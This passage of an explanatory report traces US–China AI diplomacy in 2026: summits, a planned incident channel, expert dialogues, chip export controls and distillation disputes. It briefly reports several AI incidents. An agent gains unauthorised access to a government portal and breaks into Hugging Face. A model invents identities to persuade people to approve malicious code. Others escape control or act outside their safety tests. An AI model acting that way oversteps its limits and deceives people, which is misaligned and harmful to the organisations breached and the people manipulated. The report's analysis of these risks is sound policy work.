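Mythos was only part of the reason for the revival. Relations had been steadier since the trade truce of autumn 2025, and Trump and Xi planned several meetings for 2026, so their officials needed subjects on which the leaders could show progress. The effect of Mythos is much clearer on Bessent than on Trump, whose comments on AI after the May summit were mostly about winning the race and did not mention hacking.

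Accidents over the summer made the subject more urgent. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recorded 1,664 incidents of AI escaping control by August, 306 of them in July. Some of that increase probably reflects wider use of agents and closer attention to their failures.

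Huxiu offers another explanation, based on a CNN report of 18 September. During the war with Iran that spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

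CNN published its story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu's commentator infers that the incident led to the channel. The timing is weak evidence of this, because Bessent had announced AI talks in May. American officials may have known about the mistake by then, but neither government has linked it to the dialogue.

### The Beijing summit in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University noted that before the visit, China's foreign ministry would not confirm reports of a planned AI dialogue and said only that the two sides were in contact about the trip.

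The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit, dated 17 May, covers Boeing aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but gave no date or agenda.

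American confirmation came only in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to set them while the two countries were competing. Moments later he said, "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, promising a "protocol" on good practice, aimed particularly at keeping models away from non-state actors.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the agenda might be wider than in 2024 and could include AI's effects on society, such as youth employment (Malay Mail, 2026). Such an agenda would be much broader than Bessent's protocol. After the Beijing summit, the two governments had agreed to talk but had not published a common description of the talks' purpose, and the first talks took place four months later.

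### The first exchange, in New York

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The talks focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part, and the talks lasted eight hours, according to Huxiu.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so it was the first only under that mechanism. However, He Lifeng far outranked the official who led the Chinese team in Geneva. The ministry said much more about trade than about AI, and there is no public account of how much of the day was spent on AI or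 whether technical experts attended.

Bessent used the meeting to propose an alert system for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, although these had dominated the Chinese agenda in Geneva, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

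Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed to a formal dialogue, including an emergency line. He hoped the dialogue would lead to a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, and he expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Beijing had not yet said publicly whether it accepted the alert system, so all the evidence of an agreement at that point came from the American side.

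In the same interview, Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the Hugging Face break-in and said that AI laboratories could slow their work at any time. He evidently saw no conflict between holding companies responsible for such accidents and having governments warn each other about them. The two are compatible, but a government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it what happened.

### What the September texts promise

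Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.

The two governments published separate documents rather than a joint one. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit, headed "Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China", late on 25 September. The Chinese government released its own list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item on that list.

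| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

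The two texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated the wording. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that each government counts New York as the first. The phrase "risks and benefits" suited both leaders because China had wanted to discuss economic development in Geneva and Trump describes AI as mostly a good thing.

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and began calling the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and does not mention such an agreement.

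This wording is harmless if both governments use it to mean all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that an ordinary model was not "SI", although nobody has publicly proposed reading the text that way.

The difference in dates was also minor. "By November" allowed the officials to meet earlier and, read strictly, required them to meet before the month began. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) interprets it as a deadline in November. Bessent had already spoken of meeting in Shenzhen in about two months, so both governments probably had the same meeting in mind.

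Separately from the AI item, the Chinese text also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That memorandum may matter more than the incident channel for mistakes like the one over the cargo ship, where the immediate danger was an armed boarding.

China's government welcomed the AI dialogue on 28 September as an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Press reaction to the summit as a whole was cooler, with a Manila Times report, reposted as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), calling the visit "short on breakthroughs". On AI, though, the two governments went further than in Geneva by naming a month for their next exchange.

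### What neither text specifies

The September texts contain one sentence each about the incident channel, and neither government has published detailed terms. Three matters are missing.

Neither government has said publicly which office would send a warning or answer one. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the channel for the United States, but the Treasury does not test models, and Asia Society found that several agencies share responsibility for AI. In late September, Huxiu described the channel as still a concept and noted that no Chinese body had publicly taken charge of it.

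Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to meet the threshold. If the threshold is a threat to national security, someone has to judge whether an incident meets it. Huxiu says that China insists on reciprocity in defining the threshold, so that Washington cannot set it alone.

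The texts do not require the government that receives a warning to reply, keep the information secret or tell its own companies. They set no deadline for the sender and do not settle how much it must reveal.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gaps in the September texts. American agents attacked a website that Chinese developers use to publish their models, so Beijing had an obvious interest in knowing. For Beijing to be told, OpenAI would first have had to inform an American agency. An official would then have had to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report and which Chinese office to contact. The September texts would not have required any of these steps or restricted how Beijing used the information.

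Chinese negotiators seem to have been aware of the problem. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two governments planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster.

The commentary proposed that the officials first agree on what counts as a major risk and what behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Bessent has not publicly described anything so demanding. The commentary is not an official negotiating position, but it shows that people close to the Chinese government were thinking about the practical details.

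Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could build trust with China first because Washington might move slowly. California could compare its AI rules with China's, but it could not run a warning system between the two national governments.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, a week before he was due to travel to Shenzhen. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

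He also expected the governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before companies release them and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. The September texts do not mention either subject.

The first would extend the dialogue to the work that AI safety institutes do. In May Bessent talked mainly about keeping models away from criminals, and in September about runaway agents. Testing before release is relevant to both, because a developer who finds a dangerous ability early can still restrict the model. But the officials would mostly be comparing voluntary practices, since neither government requires companies to test for catastrophic risks.

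The second is broader and vaguer than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent was talking about AI in general, and he did not explain what it would mean for people to be "in command" of a system that finds software flaws faster than any human could.

He presented both points as expectations. No Chinese official is on record as accepting either, though Xi's repeated calls for human control suggest that Beijing would not object to the second in principle. Bessent also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

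According to the account of the speech in Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Washington and Beijing were still setting up the channel six weeks after Xi's visit.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In his opening remarks, Trump talked about Iran, the trade balance and American farmers.

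The leaders publicly disagreed on AI. Trump opposed global regulation, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control and called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)).

Their positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. A government can promise to warn another about an accident without regulating anyone, and Trump had accepted the incident channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails. Xi's call for human control placed no specific duty on Chinese companies. The disagreement would matter more if Beijing insisted on binding rules or on bringing in other countries, as Yuyuan Tantian recommended.

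No known statement from either government confirms the more substantial agreement reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo is a news aggregator, and Trump's remarks against regulation the same day make a new agreement on limits less likely, so the report is too weak to rely on.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their overall relationship. The plan could include AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was a simpler subject than AI or chips, and that the governments might prefer to start with something easy.

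### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public record that the AI talks planned for November took place. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* described them as still to come. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri, who urged the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption to the article still described the talks as set for November. No known report gives a date for the talks, names a delegation or describes a result.

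The officials may have met without announcing it. Bessent was due in Shenzhen for the summit and could have discussed AI with Chinese officials there. In September the commerce ministry waited four days before confirming the New York exchange. Either government could also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. But Bessent had spoken about the meeting in advance and had reason to publicise it, so continued silence would suggest a postponement.

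| Promise | Announced | Written commitment | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | May, by both governments | Both September texts | One exchange, on 20 September |
| Second exchange | September, by Bessent | Both September texts | No public record |
| Incident channel | September, by Bessent | Both September texts | Not yet working on 10 November |
| Protocol to keep models from non-state actors | May, by Bessent | None known | No public record |
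| Exchange of testing practices | November, by Bessent | None known | No public record |
| Military crisis memorandum | September | Chinese text | No public record |

There is no public evidence that the governments have yet carried out anything in the AI item of the September texts, as the New York exchange came before those written commitments. Work on trade has moved further. The leaders set up the Board of Trade in May, and it held its first meeting by video on 13 November, with a working group on agriculture to follow. That took six months, so an incident channel that was less than three months old in early December was not unusually late.

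### The Miami summit in December

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. In the September text, China and the United States promised to support each other as hosts of APEC and the G20, and both leaders said they intended to attend. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami or a new date for the officials' exchange.

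The leaders could use the meeting to announce that the channel is working, or to name the offices that will run it. They will also have more pressing business. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that new American limits on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington would test the improved relations. The same officials handle trade and AI, so a dispute over the truce could delay the dialogue even if both governments still wanted it.

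## What have unofficial dialogues between experts contributed?

Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and American experts have produced parallel glossaries of AI terms and a series of joint warnings from leading scientists. They continued even when the two governments hardly discussed the subject. It is much harder to show that they changed policy. Some participants say the dialogues made the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons possible, but the public record shows only that the experts agreed on the principle before the two presidents announced it.

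### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

The best-documented series of dialogues grew out of a forum at Tsinghua University in July 2019. Staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked the former diplomat Fu Ying whether Chinese and American experts could discuss AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, a retired general and then president of Brookings, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, who had run defence policy at the Pentagon under Biden, later headed the American team. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

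Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, includes the participants' account of their methods. The teams consist of scholars, former officials and technology specialists. They meet in neutral countries, so neither team needs a visa from the other's government. They published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said this relieved the pressure, and that private dinners built enough trust to keep the group going when it met online during the pandemic.

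Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the group's most useful work, because a government that believes its rival is ignoring such failures has a reason to cut corners on safety itself. The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. At some meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. Each side's choice of scenarios also revealed its greatest fears to the other.

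The teams began the glossary because they were using the same words in different senses. Each team writes its own definitions, which readers can compare. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and both defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), "meaningful human control" requires an informed decision, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. This definition is far more precise than the Lima statement, but it comes only from the American experts and has no official standing.

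Experts have also worked on military accidents. Before a Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024, participants told the defence news site DefenseScoop about an exercise in which one country's autonomous weapon mistakenly kills the other's pilot. They had concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how it had tested the system. At the meeting, the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing, including how each country would investigate an accident (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024).

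In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sisson describes a crisis that starts with a technical failure or a government's dangerous use of AI and can escalate if the harmed country responds with its own AI-enabled systems. Governments would normally rank such dangers by multiplying probability by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Sisson suggests instead either counting the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system or starting with the systems closest to deployment. Replying in the same paper, Kahl proposes a shared classification of failures and incidents, advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems.

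### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists dominate the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting, and all four have signed every statement since. The Safe AI Forum organises the series with a different host each time.

| Meeting | Main proposals | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of models above a set capability; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research spending on safety | Zeng Yi; Max Tegmark of MIT |
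| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI that copies or improves itself on its own, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks | Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying; the heads of Zhipu and of ByteDance's research |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international body of safety authorities; proof from developers that their models will not cross red lines; funds for independent research | Zhipu's chief scientist; an Anthropic researcher |
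| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start | Hinton; a co-founder of the developer StepFun; the head of CAICT's AI institute |
| London, April 2026 | Tests before release for models with strong hacking skills; identity checks on their users; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Not listed here |

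The first statement appears in full in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' account, and it does not identify the officials or describe any action they took afterwards.

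Red lines are of little use unless someone can tell when a model is approaching one, so the Venice statement, reproduced at length in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds early-warning thresholds. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist signed in Venice, but the company has not published thresholds of its own.

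The London declaration addresses nearer dangers, and its signatories expected that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination, and they wanted a "legal compact" on testing because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text in both languages. For open-weight models, the signatories recommended filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data. Moonshot did something similar with hacking material six months later, though there is no evidence that it took the idea from the declaration.

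### The Singapore Consensus and other work in 2026

Singapore has brought together a much broader group to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A second meeting, in May 2026, led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as CAICT and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Nobody is listed from CAISI. Chinese testers can evidently work on a common text with several of the Network's members, although China is not a member.

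The contributors argue that countries can share much safety research without much weakening their competitive position, as long as they leave out sensitive intellectual property. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways of removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users can't train it back in. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Developers had too little incentive to use those methods, a problem that a research agenda cannot fix.

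Smaller groups each focus on a single risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Concordia AI have set up a working group on testing models' biological capabilities, with experts from China, the EU, Britain and the United States (NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*).

NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a busy network of bilateral talks in September. The National Committee on US–China Relations runs several, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies has one on economics that includes AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, had joined several talks in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and heard "a sense of shared vulnerability". Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, found that Chinese participants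 still saw their country as the underdog but now thought AI too important not to discuss.

### Have these talks influenced policy?

The clearest documented case concerns military contacts in general. China cut off military talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the US side floated ideas for resuming the talks in Track II meetings, then negotiated their resumption officially. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them at Woodside in 2023. Beran was describing her own work, so her account is good evidence that officials use unofficial talks to try out ideas.

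Human control of nuclear decisions is the best test of what unofficial dialogues have contributed on AI. In the weeks before the official Geneva meeting of May 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams believed humans "must maintain control over" the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents endorsed almost the same principle in Lima that November. Shanahan told NPR that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" between experts. Kahl more modestly said that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which participants in the dialogue had already agreed.

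Kahl's version is safer because Washington was already pressing Beijing on the principle in 2023, so both governments knew the idea before Brookings published it. The experts may have agreed on it privately much earlier, and Chinese participants may have persuaded their government that it was not an American trap. That would have been a real contribution, but no known official account from either country confirms it. Experts can also get ideas from governments, as Kahl's move from the Pentagon to the dialogue suggests.

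An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting similarly told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been on the leaders' list at Woodside without Track II. This is plausible because officials had to become comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. But the participant offered no document or named official to support the claim.

The evidence that unofficial dialogues contributed to the incident channel is weaker still. Kahl had proposed standard procedures for communicating when military AI causes unintended effects. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* sets out a wider scheme with notification procedures and reviews after each incident. In June 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a founding member of the dialogue, called for stronger communication about major AI incidents. The alert system Bessent proposed in September clearly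 resembles these ideas, but that summer's accidents gave him a separate reason to propose it.

Experts may influence how the channel works more than they influenced its creation, because the official texts leave out almost all the details. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in October that the governments begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan also said that official talks matter because they give Chinese participants a "green light from the top".

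### Objections to the dialogues

Sceptics doubt that Chinese participants can speak freely about their government. At the public Brookings event, a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and the group was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. The American participants could not speak for their armed forces either, but they could cite those published policies.

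People speak more frankly in private meetings. The anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting recalled a Chinese official who once proposed a 75% safety level for weapons and asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The remark may have been a joke, but it was hardly scripted. Chinese participants also disagree among themselves, such as over whether current methods could lead to AI that matches human abilities. Even cautious scholars can help Washington judge what Beijing might accept, though American officials would be unwise to treat private remarks as policy.

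Another complaint is that the same people keep meeting. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* partly support this. Seven people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang also sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, as does Meserole. Familiarity helps people talk about sensitive matters, but agreement among scientists who were already worried is weak evidence of opinion in either government. New participants help, and 11 of the 32 signatories in Shanghai had not signed before. Two of them work at CAICT, which tests models for the industry ministry and so is much closer to policy than a university.

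The talks may also pass on useful knowledge. The former American official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. That reasoning is convincing for definitions and principles, but less so for weapons testing, because advice that prevents accidents could also make Chinese weapons more reliable. Kahl suggests that the two armed forces exchange testing principles and descriptions of their processes, but no code. A similar limit would suit talks on hacking and biology, where the methods for finding a dangerous ability can help someone use it.

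### Money and legal limits

The dialogues depend on a few donors. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, and Berggruen also hosted the scientists in Venice. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, has his own cause, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens", though Brookings stresses its independence. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

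American sanctions can also discourage participation. Xiao Qian said at the Brookings event that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the scientists in March 2024, is now on the US Entity List, as is Zhipu. The listing does not forbid conversation. People from both organisations signed the statements in Beijing and Venice, but nobody from either signed in Shanghai in July 2025, six months after the US listed Zhipu. The Shanghai meeting had different hosts, which may fully explain the change.

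## Why is cooperation on AI risk so hard?

Cooperation on AI risk is hard because the United States and China both want to lead in AI, and neither can be sure that the other would hold back if it held back itself. Disputes over chips and copied models add to the mistrust. Both governments also keep their most important military systems secret. Politicians in Washington gain little from making concessions to China. The two governments still talk because some dangers threaten both countries, whichever is ahead.

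### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose either to race or to be cautious, which means testing models thoroughly and delaying dangerous ones. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| | The other country is cautious | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both are cautious, but a country that is cautious alone gets nothing. If the other country is cautious with probability *p*, caution has an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Caution has the higher payoff only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that put the probability at 60% would race, even though it would rather both were cautious.

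Now suppose that racing alone gives 5 instead of 3. Racing then averages 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious, and both countries would end up with 2 instead of 4. Talks can help just by building trust in the first version, but in the second an agreement would also have to make racing less rewarding.

Which version applies depends largely on beliefs about how much a lead is worth and how dangerous racing is. An AI accident can hurt both countries whoever causes it, so the table subtracts the extra danger of racing from every result in which either country races. These numbers are also invented.

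| Belief | Racing alone | Both racing | Cautious alone | Caution pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A lead is worth 2 more | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never pays |
| Racing costs everyone 1 more | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| A lead is worth 2 more and racing costs everyone 2 more | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2/3 |

President Trump's public statements fit the second row. Before Xi's visit in September, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said his leadership and regulatory powers were protection enough, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is closer to the last row. He wants developers to slow down so that safety research can catch up, but also believes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", as Lim and Kok reported.

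Chinese leaders' views on AI risk are harder to determine. Xi warns of the dangers, but his government sets ambitious targets for adopting AI and rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace. The accidents of summer 2026 gave the US and Chinese governments reason to think AI is more dangerous than they had believed. According to Welch, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems, and China's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of its safety tests.

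### Export controls

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It both loosened and tightened the rules in 2026.

| Chips | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The most advanced chips, sold to China | Officials normally refuse a licence |
| Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, sold to China | Officials decide case by case, under conditions |
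| Chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Exporters need a licence above a set amount of computing power |
| Chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Exporters need a licence unless the buyer is American |

The second row covers a January policy from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows a company to sell China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and the sales must not delay American orders.

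The last two rows, from November, deal with a gap in the earlier rules. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing power. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule would reach it. Companies can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked data centres. Companies that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

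Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and the wording of the US rules partly supports this view. The January rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". The November rule is meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

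The November rule makes it even harder to separate safety from chips because of who wrote it. Commerce's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China. When he suggests that both countries test their models more carefully before release, Chinese officials hear it from the department that has just written a rule to slow Chinese models down. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

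Washington defends its restrictions on the grounds that advanced models can help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The November rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which suggests that Washington is not trying to hold back all Chinese computing. But the models that could help an army are largely the same ones that Chinese companies sell to banks and programmers. A rule aimed at military use therefore restricts commercial use too, so Beijing can understand American policy correctly and still feel threatened by it.

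US chip controls seem to be slowing Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people who told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A company in that position has fewer resources for safety testing, and a government that already feels behind has more reason to fear that being cautious alone would put it further behind.

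### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make a small model behave like a larger one of their own. American officials object to Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese users through resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and some allegedly tried to capture the models' step-by-step reasoning. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they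 call it the core of these companies' strategy and believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

China had answered the charge in July, when American officials were already talking about sanctions. Its commerce ministry called the threats "AI hegemony" and pointed out that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also said many American companies "have distilled Chinese models", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

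The point about timing is weak, because a developer can start copying a model on the day it goes on sale, and by most measures Chinese models are months behind. The complaint of a double standard has more merit, since distillation is common in the industry. But Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas American companies' terms forbid what the agencies describe.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from Z.ai, which missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, but a single anonymous account isn't enough to establish how much Z.ai depended on the practice. On 23 November the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design made it as good as models about three to four times its size.

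Washington has so far done less about distillation than it threatened. In mid-October, Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Anthropic had acted on its own, for instance by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Later that month, the United States told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It also imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026)). The Ding case concerned stolen documents rather than distillation, but China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and the ban in a single statement.

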